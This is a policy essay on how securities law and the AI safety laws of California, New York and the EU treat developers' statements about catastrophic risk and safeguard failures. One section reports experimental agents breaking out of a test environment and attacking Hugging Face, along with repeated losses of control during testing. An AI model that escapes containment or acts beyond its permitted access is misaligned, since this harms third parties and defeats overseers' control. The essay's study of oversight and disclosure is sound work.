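A developer that publishes nothing about its safeguards makes a pure omission, but one that lists its filters and warns that they could fail may be telling a half-truth if it leaves out a failure it knows about. This gives developers a reason to say nothing, which is unfortunate if the aim is to get them to describe their safeguards. A required list of topics, such as the one in Anthropic's own policy, weakens that incentive because anyone who compares the report with the list can see what is missing.

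### Are warnings opinions?

Michael Kahn, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, has proposed that judges settle the disagreement between the courts by treating risk warnings as statements of opinion and applying the test from *Omnicare*, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (2025). An investor would then have to show that the warning was insincere, contained a false statement of fact, or was misleading because of what it left out.

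This argument has some merit, because a company has to judge which dangers to mention and how serious they are, and two careful companies in the same position could reasonably choose differently. The *Omnicare* test allows for such differences, and judges already know how to apply it.

Treating the whole warning as an opinion would probably change less than supporters of that approach hope. Whether outsiders got into Facebook's data is a question of fact, and readers would still assume that Facebook had considered what it knew about past incidents when it formed its opinion. A company that had just discovered a serious incident and still wrote that one "could" happen would therefore face much the same complaint under the omission part of the test.

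Kahn also advises companies to consider stating that their warnings are opinions about future risks and do not assert anything about the past. That may well help in court, because the company would have told readers not to draw the inference that got Alphabet into trouble. The same statement would be nearly useless in a risk report, because people read the report partly to find out whether the safeguards have held so far, and the developer would be declining to answer.

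### "Our safeguards could fail", before and after

A hypothetical developer uses a filter to screen conversations for help with biological weapons. It publishes a report in February, when it knows of no failure. In April, its staff discover that a software update switched the filter off for nine days on a service for business customers. The next report is due in May.

The developer could write "our safeguards could fail" in both reports, and the sentence would be true each time, but readers couldn't tell that anything had changed. The passages below are longer, but they separate what has happened from what might happen.

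| Part of the passage | February, with no known failure | May, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Record so far | We know of no period in which the weapons filter was off on a live service. We check this weekly, on our two largest services only. | From April 3 to April 11, an update switched off the weapons filter on our business service. About 40,000 people had access. |
| Consequences | None known. | We searched all 2.1 million conversations from those days with a second filter and read the 85 it flagged. We found no serious help with a weapon. The search may have missed some. |
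| What could still happen | An update could switch the filter off on a service we do not check, and we might not notice for weeks. | The same thing could happen again. We now check every service hourly, but the check cannot detect a filter that is running and working badly. |
| Effect on the rating | We rate the risk as low, assuming the filter runs on every service. | That assumption was wrong for nine days. We still rate the risk as low, because few of the users had relevant training. |

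In May, the developer has to report the failure as something that happened, not something that could happen, and say how large it was. "Our filters have occasionally been unavailable" would leave readers, like Hesai's investors, knowing the direction of the problem but not its scale. The developer also has to recheck every other sentence that assumed the filter was on, including the rating. This last step is the easiest to forget because those sentences may be in different chapters written by different people.

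If the developer were a listed company and a court followed the Ninth Circuit, the safe harbor could protect at most the third row of the table. The other rows concern the past and present, including the rating, which is a judgment about current risk. The developer could not safely omit the episode from the May report just because it had fixed the filter by then, as Alphabet's case shows. The February report would be easier to defend, even if the failure had begun before it, provided that nobody at the company knew. "We know of no period" would still be true, and readers can see from the sentence about the two largest services where the developer has not looked.

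### Would this make reports swell?

Companies object that a duty to disclose past events would lengthen documents that are already long. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing U.S. Capital Markets*, Atkins recalled that when the SEC extended the requirement for risk warnings to annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The risk section is now one of the longest in the average annual report. In 2020, the SEC began to require a summary of any risk section over fifteen pages, and many companies kept their long sections and added a summary. Anthropic's IPO filing contains about 90 pages of warnings, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026).

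Sidley Austin says lawyers are afraid to leave out any risk, however generic, because investors could sue over a material omission if it materializes. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reports that companies and industry groups have told the SEC much the same, while investors have defended robust disclosure. Companies have an interest in this explanation because it supports requests for more legal protection, but it fits the way the documents read.

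If it is right, though, the added length comes mostly from hypothetical warnings that apply to everyone, which are easy to write because they require no investigation. A duty to disclose known events affects a different part of the document and often replaces a vague sentence with a definite one. In the example above, the May passage is about 40 words longer than the February one.

The reforms proposed in 2026 also target generic risks. Atkins suggested that the SEC or a company could publish common risks once, in a separate list, or that a new safe harbor could protect companies that don't mention well-publicized events likely to affect most companies. Sidley Austin wants protection for leaving out generic risks, plus a cap of perhaps 20 to 25 pages. A filter failure that only one developer knows about is neither generic nor well publicized, so the company would still have to report it under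 all of these reforms. A strict page cap might lead companies to omit some incidents, but Sidley Austin would let a company exceed the cap with a written explanation.

The objection is stronger for small failures. A filter that screens millions of conversations will make mistakes every day, and a lawyer might want to list them all, because after a disaster a two-minute outage the month before can look like a warning that the company ignored. Judges tolerate some omissions. In the SolarWinds case, the judge held that two security incidents in 2020 did not oblige the company to rewrite its warnings, which already described the danger of a cyberattack in stark terms. Still, a developer can't know in advance which incidents a judge will consider material. It could describe the serious failures individually and report the minor ones as a count, with the longest outage and the number of users affected.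 That takes a few lines, but the developer has to keep records of the minor failures.

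## Does the threat of liability make company disclosures more informative?

Investors have more reason to believe a company's statements if a court can punish it for false ones. But the threat of punishment can also push the company toward vague wording or silence. Researchers who studied thousands of corporate filings found some evidence of both effects.

Suppose a company gains $10 million if investors believe that its product fails less than 1% of the time, and losing a lawsuit over that claim costs $100 million. A company that makes the claim knowing it is false has a 50% chance of losing a lawsuit. A company that honestly believes the claim has a 5% chance, because its data may be wrong or a court may make a mistake. The dishonest company would expect to lose $50 million, which is more than it would gain, so it keeps quiet. The honest company expects to lose only $5 million, so it makes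 the claim. Investors can then trust the claim, because only a company that believes it has a reason to make it.

A penalty below $20 million is too small to deter a dishonest company from lying. A penalty above $200 million also deters an honest company from making a specific claim, so it will write "our product is highly reliable" instead. The scienter requirement protects companies that make honest mistakes, so courts can impose larger penalties without deterring honest disclosure, but it also makes lies harder to prove.

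### Labelling sentences as fact or opinion

The most direct test is *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, by the Berkeley law professors Badawi and Baker (2026). They adapted FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial news, using several hundred sentences they had labelled by hand. They then used it to label sentences in 17,276 annual reports and 2,229 IPO prospectuses.

Under their rule, a fact is a statement that someone could verify, such as "some open source software mimics the features and functionality of our products". An opinion describes a state of mind, as in "we believe". Sentences with "may" or "could" also count as opinions, because courts generally treat them as forward-looking statements that cannot support a lawsuit.

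The model was fairly accurate on hand-labelled sentences not used in its training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of true cases it identified, was 0.91 for opinions and 0.90 for facts, where 1 is perfect. It scored much lower, 0.52, on the few sentences that were neither. Badawi and Baker counted a sentence only when the model was more than 80% confident. This threshold excluded one company's sentence beginning "We expect approval", which the model had labelled a fact with 60% confidence.

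The labels depend only on a statement's wording, so "Our filter screens every conversation" would count as a fact even if the filter was off. The rule for "could" also differs slightly from the law, since courts in the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over a warning that something could happen when it already had.

Companies' risk sections became longer and less factual between 2007 and 2021. The average section grew from about 4,500 words to about 16,100, and the share of classified sentences that were facts fell from 56% to 48%. In the section where managers discuss their results, that share stayed at 90% or more.

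### Higher returns and more lawsuits

Badawi and Baker then compared each company's risk section with its own section from the year before. When the factual share rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical change, the company's stock return relative to the market was 0.22 percentage points higher from the day before the filing to ten trading days after it. Over twenty trading days, it was 0.37 points higher. When the word count rose by one standard deviation, the relative return over the longer period was 0.22 points lower.

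The same increase in facts raised the chance of a securities class action over the next two years by 0.5 percentage points. The estimate for the first year alone was 0.3 points and statistically weaker. Badawi and Baker don't report how often companies in the sample were sued overall, so it is hard to say whether half a point is a large increase.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that factual wording is worth the legal risk. A company worth $10 billion would gain $37 million over the twenty days and face an extra 1-in-200 chance of a lawsuit. A lawsuit would have to cost $7.4 billion, most of the company's value, to cancel the gain. Yet companies moved away from factual wording. Managers may fear lawsuits far more than shareholders have reason to, or something other than the wording may have raised the share price.

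The second explanation is a serious possibility because companies don't change their wording at random. A company that has just settled a dispute has something definite to report, and the settlement itself may raise its share price. A company that has just recalled a product will replace "could" with "has", and the recall may lead to a lawsuit however the company describes it. Badawi and Baker controlled for lasting differences between companies, events that affected every company in a given year and the number of uncertain words in the report, but these controls don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news behind it.

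### Share offerings before and after Omnicare

For the prospectuses, Badawi and Baker measured how well informed investors were by how much the share price rose on the first day of trading. If a company sells shares at $20 and they close at $25, it could have raised more money. Economists often interpret such a jump as a discount that investors demanded because the company knew more than they did. The median jump in the sample was 8% and the average was 19%.

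In the 882 offerings before *Omnicare*, companies with more factual risk sections had much smaller jumps. In the 1,347 offerings after it, that relationship largely disappeared, and the average jump was about 25% whether the section was factual or not. Companies also stated more opinions after the decision.

Badawi and Baker estimated how large the later jumps would have been if investors had priced those prospectuses the way they priced the earlier ones. Nearly all of the increase came from the change in pricing, and almost none from the shift toward opinions. They interpret this to mean that *Omnicare* made it easier to sue over opinions in the circuits with the most public companies, so investors had less reason to prefer facts.

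That explains why the gap between facts and opinions narrowed, but not why the jumps grew. If opinions had become more trustworthy, investors should have demanded smaller discounts, especially from companies that relied on opinions. The decision also applied to the whole country at once, leaving no comparable group of unaffected companies, and the later period includes the pandemic. Companies in the Sixth Circuit, where the decision made such suits harder, were too few to provide a useful comparison. The evidence from annual reports that investors reward facts is therefore stronger than the evidence from IPOs that *Omnicare* improved opinions.

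### Does legal protection produce more forecasts?

Congress hoped that the 1995 safe harbor would lead companies to publish more forecasts. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that it did among 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies. The increase was larger for companies at greater risk of a lawsuit, as one would expect if fear of being sued had held them back. Forecast errors did not change significantly, so the extra forecasts were apparently no less accurate.

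An earlier version of the research covered 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Stanford Business School (1998) reported that companies, particularly computer and software firms, had also begun to give narrower ranges. SEC staff, who reviewed the law soon after it passed, found companies "reluctant to provide significantly more forward-looking disclosure".

Joel Houston and three other finance researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that companies published fewer forecasts when lawsuits became less likely, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). They studied a 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling that made fraud suits harder to bring in nine western states, and matched 467 companies there with 467 similar companies elsewhere. The two groups had published about the same number of forecasts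 before the ruling. Three years later, the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5.

| Change in the law | Effect on lawsuits | Forecasts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor, 1995 | Harder to sue over forecasts | More |
| Ninth Circuit ruling, 1999 | Harder to sue companies in nine western states | Fewer |
| Nevada law, 2001 | Lower risk of lawsuits for Nevada companies | Fewer |
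| Supreme Court ruling, 2007 | Easier again to sue in the nine western states | More |
| Supreme Court ruling, 2010 | Investors who bought shares on foreign exchanges can no longer sue in US courts | Fewer, especially at companies with more foreign trading |

The 1999 result is stronger evidence than the 1995 one because it has a comparison group and because the effect reversed when the law did. But both results may be right. The safe harbor protected companies that spoke, while the 1999 ruling also protected companies that withheld bad news. Without the threat of a lawsuit, those companies had less reason to warn investors early. On this reading, companies publish more when the law reduces the risk of speaking and less when it reduces the risk of staying silent. *Macquarie* reduced the risk of staying silent in 2024 by ending fraud suits over pure omissions.

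### If specific warnings are useful, why are so many vague?

Risk sections do contain information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) found in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors appeared to use this information when pricing the shares.

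In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) tested whether detail helps. They measured detail as the share of words in a risk section that were names, places, dates, percentages or sums of money. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence about "one supplier" in "one of our geographic segments".

When a company's risk section was more specific, its share price moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing. To check whether companies that write specific risk sections just have more volatile shares, Hope and colleagues matched the 2006 scores with price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk sections in annual reports. The relationship disappeared, which suggests that investors were reacting to the text. The link between specificity and price movements around the filing appeared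 only among companies that had little to fear from competitors reading the details.

Specific warnings seem to help professionals too. Morgan Stanley's analysts publish a good-case and a bad-case valuation for each company, and a wide gap between the two should mean the share price is likely to surprise people. Hope and colleagues found that the gap reliably predicted such surprises only for companies with more specific risk sections.

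In the experiments in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, people were more willing to invest after reading specific details about a risk's causes, and less willing after reading specific details about its consequences. A company that wants investors therefore has a reason to be specific about causes and vague about consequences. An AI developer might similarly describe in detail how a filter could fail but say little about how many people could die as a result.

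Judges may also reward long, vague warnings. The 2018 working paper *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* covers 144 lawsuits in which judges ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough for the safe harbor. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in length lowered the probability of an "inadequate" ruling by 7.6%, and the same move toward less specific language lowered it by 13.7%. One judge noted approvingly that Motorola's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages".

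The result makes sense because vague warnings cover more of the things that can go wrong, but it conflicts with what Congress and the SEC asked for. It is only a correlation, and the vaguer warnings may have been better in other ways. The SEC's letters to companies also encourage longer disclosures. In a sample of 200 letters about risk factors, SEC staff asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only 7 times.

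Fear of lawsuits improved warnings in other ways. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, followed 181 companies with a high risk of being sued and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010. Warnings were optional until 2005, when the SEC made risk sections compulsory in most annual reports. The high-risk companies wrote more, used more readable language and changed more of the text each year. The median length for low-risk companies never exceeded 600 words.

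After 2005, the low-risk companies wrote much more and largely caught up with high-risk companies in readability and in how much they revised, though their warnings were still typically less than half as long. A requirement to address the subject evidently affected companies that had little fear of lawsuits. But the decline in factual sentences that Badawi and Baker measured happened entirely while that requirement was in force, so the requirement was better at getting companies to address the subject than at preventing vague disclosures.

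### What companies tell investors about AI

The share of listed companies that mention AI in the risk sections of their annual reports rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, according to a search of more than 30,000 reports in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). Most of the mentions that the researchers examined closely were about regulation, lawsuits and competition.

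None of the 50 companies whose AI warnings were read in detail mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. The 50 included the ten largest listed US technology companies. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were among them and have AI safety policies about such capabilities, so ignorance can't explain their omission. Big technology companies often attributed harm to misuse by others and described their own systems' weaknesses in general or hypothetical terms.

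Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting technical limitations. A simpler explanation is that annual reports cover risks to the business, and a company may not think a catastrophe is likely enough to matter to shareholders. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't systematically measure how much of the wording was boilerplate.

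### What would reward precision in a risk report?

An AI developer with no listed shares has no share price that could rise when it publishes a precise risk report. People who live where an attack might happen would benefit from precision, but they don't pay the developer. Customers choosing a coding assistant probably care more about its quality than about whether its maker rates a risk as "low" or "very low".

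Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, identify other rewards for disclosure. A developer that publishes details about its internal use of AI may earn the trust of governments and the public, and may want a reputation as "best in class". They also acknowledge the risks: details can help competitors, and admitting that models work with little human oversight can attract regulators. They recommend giving high-level summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This makes candor less risky for developers, but most readers get the vaguer version.

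Another possible reward for disclosure is agreement from a respected reviewer. For instance, Anthropic sent METR examples of model mistakes, which METR found reassuring. Anthropic could then cite METR's agreement with its February rating on automated research. This works only when developers invite reviewers and readers know which reviewers to trust.

In the invented example from the start of this section, if a believed claim is worth $1 million instead of $10 million, an honest developer stops making the claim once the penalty exceeds $20 million. Detection matters even more, because if outsiders discover only 5% of lies, a liar runs the same risk as an honest developer that made a mistake, and no penalty can deter one without deterring the other. Investors eventually see a company's sales, but outsiders may never learn whether a filter was running. Raising fines without making claims easier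 for outsiders to check would therefore do little for honesty and might make reports vaguer.

One objection to heavy penalties is that developers have little incentive to mislead. A slightly better rating brings in little revenue, and many employees can recognize a false statement. Anthropic itself disclosed a gap in its bioweapon filters. If most developers behave like this, heavy penalties would mainly punish honest mistakes.

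This argument is plausible for routine claims but weaker when the stakes are high. Crossing a capability threshold can require expensive security measures or delay a release, and the US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that perceived danger can take a product off the market. A developer close to a threshold therefore has a strong reason to interpret unclear evidence favorably, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic's disclosure is also only one case.

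Liability could instead stop developers from talking about catastrophe. Bloomberg Law similarly argues that companies will offer fewer forecasts if their warnings expose them to lawsuits. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, like California's, gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage staff from discussing the subject in interviews and blog posts, where no rule requires them to say anything. The public could lose some of developers' frankest statements, including rough guesses that nobody could prove.

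The worry applies less to a report with required topics, although a developer could still address them with statements like "we take this risk seriously". Experience with annual reports suggests that many would, unless the rules also required particular facts, such as how long a filter was off and how many people had access.

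## What do AI safety laws require of these statements?

California was the first US state to forbid AI developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk, and New York has since passed a similar law. The European Union's code of practice calls for far more detail about each model, but most of that detail goes to regulators.

### California's ban and its exception

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, prohibits frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban covers statements in interviews and blog posts as well as official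 documents.

The act exempts a statement if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers added this exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

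The exception treats facts and opinions alike. Whether a developer writes "the filter was on" or "the risk is very low", the state has to ask whether the developer believed it and whether the belief was reasonable. In investor law, by contrast, *Omnicare* requires an investor to do more than say that a company lacked reasonable grounds for an opinion. The investor has to identify a specific fact that the company left out. California's attorney general may be able to argue more broadly that no careful developer would have called the risk "very low" on such thin evidence.

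A developer would probably reply that the exception matters only after the state has shown that a statement was false or misleading, and that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it was careless. SB 53 doesn't settle this, and it doesn't specify who has to prove good faith.

| Statement | Investor law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact that the company had honestly and carefully checked | The company is liable under Section 11 but not under Rule 10b-5 | Exempt |
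| A sincere opinion without reasonable grounds | Not false, but misleading if it leaves out a specific fact that conflicts with what readers would assume | Not exempt, if the state shows it was false or misleading |
| A forecast that the company knows is false, with good warnings | Protected, if courts read the safe harbor literally | Not exempt |
| A sincere forecast with no warnings | Protected by the safe harbor | Exempt if reasonable |
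| Silence on a required topic | Investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5, though other rules may apply | The state can seek a penalty for a report that lacks required contents |

SB 53 is more forgiving than Section 11 of factual errors, such as the one in Anthropic's February account of its weapons filters. The company had not thought of its contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so it would probably pass the good-faith test. Whether its account was reasonable depends on whether a careful company would have checked those platforms within eleven months.

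SB 53 also requires no cautionary language. A warning may help a developer show that a forecast was reasonable or that readers were not misled, but it doesn't protect a developer who knew the forecast was false. This rule seems better for readers than the investor safe harbor, but it gives developers less certainty because a court decides what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

The $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and far below the $20 million needed to deter a lie in the earlier hypothetical example. But the state can seek a separate penalty for each violation, and bad publicity might cost a company more than the fine.

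### What a Californian report has to contain

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. The summaries must cover the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to include sample sizes, test methods or levels of confidence. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had assessed biological risk under its framework, found the risk low and used no outside evaluators.

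In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act standardizes the topics, but each developer chooses its own capability thresholds, so two developers may report "below the threshold" for very different models.

The safety framework has more legal force than the summaries. A large developer must publish one, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. This makes commitments in the framework enforceable and therefore more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to change "we will" to "we aim to".

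Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither this rule nor the similar one in Anthropic's policy lets readers find out which safeguard has a caveat.

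The state receives two kinds of report that are exempt from its public records law. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. All developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

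### Which catastrophe?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage, while Anthropic reserves the term for far larger disasters, so a rating of "low" that is accurate under Anthropic's definition could be misleading under the statute's. Anthropic could answer that it had explained what it meant, as Cruise did about "fully driverless". It would be safer to give a rating under each definition, or to keep a separate framework for the legal definition, as OpenAI does.

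Conversely, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research, which is not on SB 53's list of incidents: help with weapons, certain crimes and cyberattacks without human oversight, and models that evade control. A misleading statement about how much AI is speeding up research may therefore fall outside the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the state can link it to one of those incidents. The attorney general might still challenge it as a misleading statement about how the company applied its framework.

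### New York's amended law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an overhauled version on March 27, 2026. The new text closely follows California's frontier AI law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

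An earlier text of New York's law, summarized by the National Law Review, barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. The amended law, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), bans any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management. The state no longer has to prove that the developer knew the statement was false or misleading, and a remark in an interview could violate the ban. Because New York's law is so similar to California's, New York will probably treat sincere and reasonable opinions much as California does.

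New York's basic transparency report has the same seven items as California's, including the model's release date and the languages it supports. None of these items covers how dangerous the model is. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department regulates banks and is used to reading confidential reports from companies it supervises. This may be a useful difference from California, where the summaries go to an agency that mainly prepares for disasters.

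New York is stricter about repeat violations. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to say how uncertain their conclusions are.

### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes provisions on uncertainty. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the act and show their compliance another way.

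Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses "systemic risk", the act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must explain in detail why they consider the risk acceptable, how large a safety margin they have left, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

The last requirement makes a judgment much easier to check later. Suppose Anthropic had written in February that its rating for known biological weapons would no longer hold if outsiders could use its models without filters. Then, when staff found the gap on the contractors' platforms, nobody would have had to argue about whether it mattered to the rating.

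| Subject | SB 53's public report | The EU code's model report |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | No requirement | Uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model |
| Method | A summary of the assessments and their results | How the company ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs |
| Outside evaluation | The extent to which outside evaluators took part | Independent evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company could not find a qualified evaluator |
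| Reason for going ahead | No requirement | Why the risk is acceptable, and who influenced the decision |

The random samples are a good idea because they show a reader what a "passed" test looked like without relying on the company to choose the examples. But the AI Office is usually the only reader. Signatories publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. The public, including in California, may therefore learn less about a model than the AI Office does.

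The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can disagree, but the code contains no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. The code lets companies express their estimates in words, so "low" can appear in a European report too.

The two regimes also cover different risks. The code treats large-scale harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but SB 53 does not list it. A result like the one from Anthropic's influence-campaign test therefore belongs in a European report even if California does not require it.

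The rules on truthfulness are mostly in the AI Act itself. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Because the rule covers incomplete information, a company can also be fined for an accurate answer if it intentionally or negligently leaves out part of what was requested.

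### Who checks?

SB 53's main weakness is that it requires developers to describe their tests and safeguards but doesn't require anyone to verify the descriptions. The act gives no agency the power to rerun a test or inspect a filter, and it doesn't require an outside audit. The attorney general can investigate only after someone suspects a violation.

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI audits. One sets criteria for independent verification organizations. The other requires the state to set up a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the term means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could check whether a developer has a system for logging filter failures.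 That check would not show whether the developer was right to rate a risk as "low", because a company with excellent controls could still get the rating wrong.

Illinois goes further with an act, signed in July, that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The trade association BSA opposed California's laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. That is a reasonable concern for companies working in many states, but without such laws, a developer's statements about its filters would be no easier to check while those standards develop.

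### Staff who know that a statement is false

Without routine audits, the state depends heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who makes a report with reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Since a materially misleading statement can violate the act, an employee who reports one does not also have to show that a disaster is likely.

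The act protects covered employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not those who go to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. This is a strong protection because employers can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

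SB 53's whistleblower protection applies to few people, however. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The amendments removed contractors altogether. Contractors were the people best placed to notice when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off, and SB 53 would not have protected one who reported it. An engineer who maintains the logs but has no responsibility for safety would also be excluded, though California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, might still protect that engineer.

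### Does California accuse OpenAI of lying?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and lawmakers had narrowed some incident categories to cover only incidents that result in harm. OpenAI itself revealed the attack, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation.

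California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges inadequate safeguards and misleading statements. Its first allegation is that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". It alleges that OpenAI misled people by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs of a breakout in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

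These are mostly claims about statements of practice. Logs can show whether anyone was monitoring the tests. Whether the test environment was secure enough is more of a judgment, and OpenAI could argue that it reasonably believed it was. The alleged warning signs matter because they may have made a belief that was reasonable in May unreasonable by July.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could use a violation of SB 53 to support its case. Some allegations would suit such a claim, including that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. But the state would have to show that those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, or that the allegedly misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53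 defines it.

None of this has been tried in court. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The complaint also shows how hard it can be for a state to check a developer's account. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint alleges that, when subpoenaed, OpenAI supplied only a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even an enforcer with subpoena power could not readily compare OpenAI's statements with its records.

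Florida's Attorney General also relied on general consumer law in a June 2026 suit that accused OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe" to use ChatGPT. The case concerns harms such as self-harm and violence, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a rating of catastrophic risk.

A private lawsuit under California's unfair competition law may worry developers who are candid about risk. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organizations ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The groups write that "Defendants are not wrong", and use the warnings as evidence that the companies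 know their products are dangerous.

SB 53's exception for reasonable statements would not help in such a case, because nobody claims that the warnings were false. A developer's lawyers could conclude that a frank estimate is legally risky even when it is sincere and well supported. The groups may lose, and the companies would struggle to withdraw years of public warnings, but the suit gives developers another reason to write "risks remain" instead of giving a number.

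### Could Congress override the states?

Congress had not replaced any of these state laws by mid-November 2026. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the executive order President Trump issued in late 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it can't repeal them.

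The White House and California have since diverged further on AI regulation. On September 30, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Governor Newsom signed more AI bills the same day.

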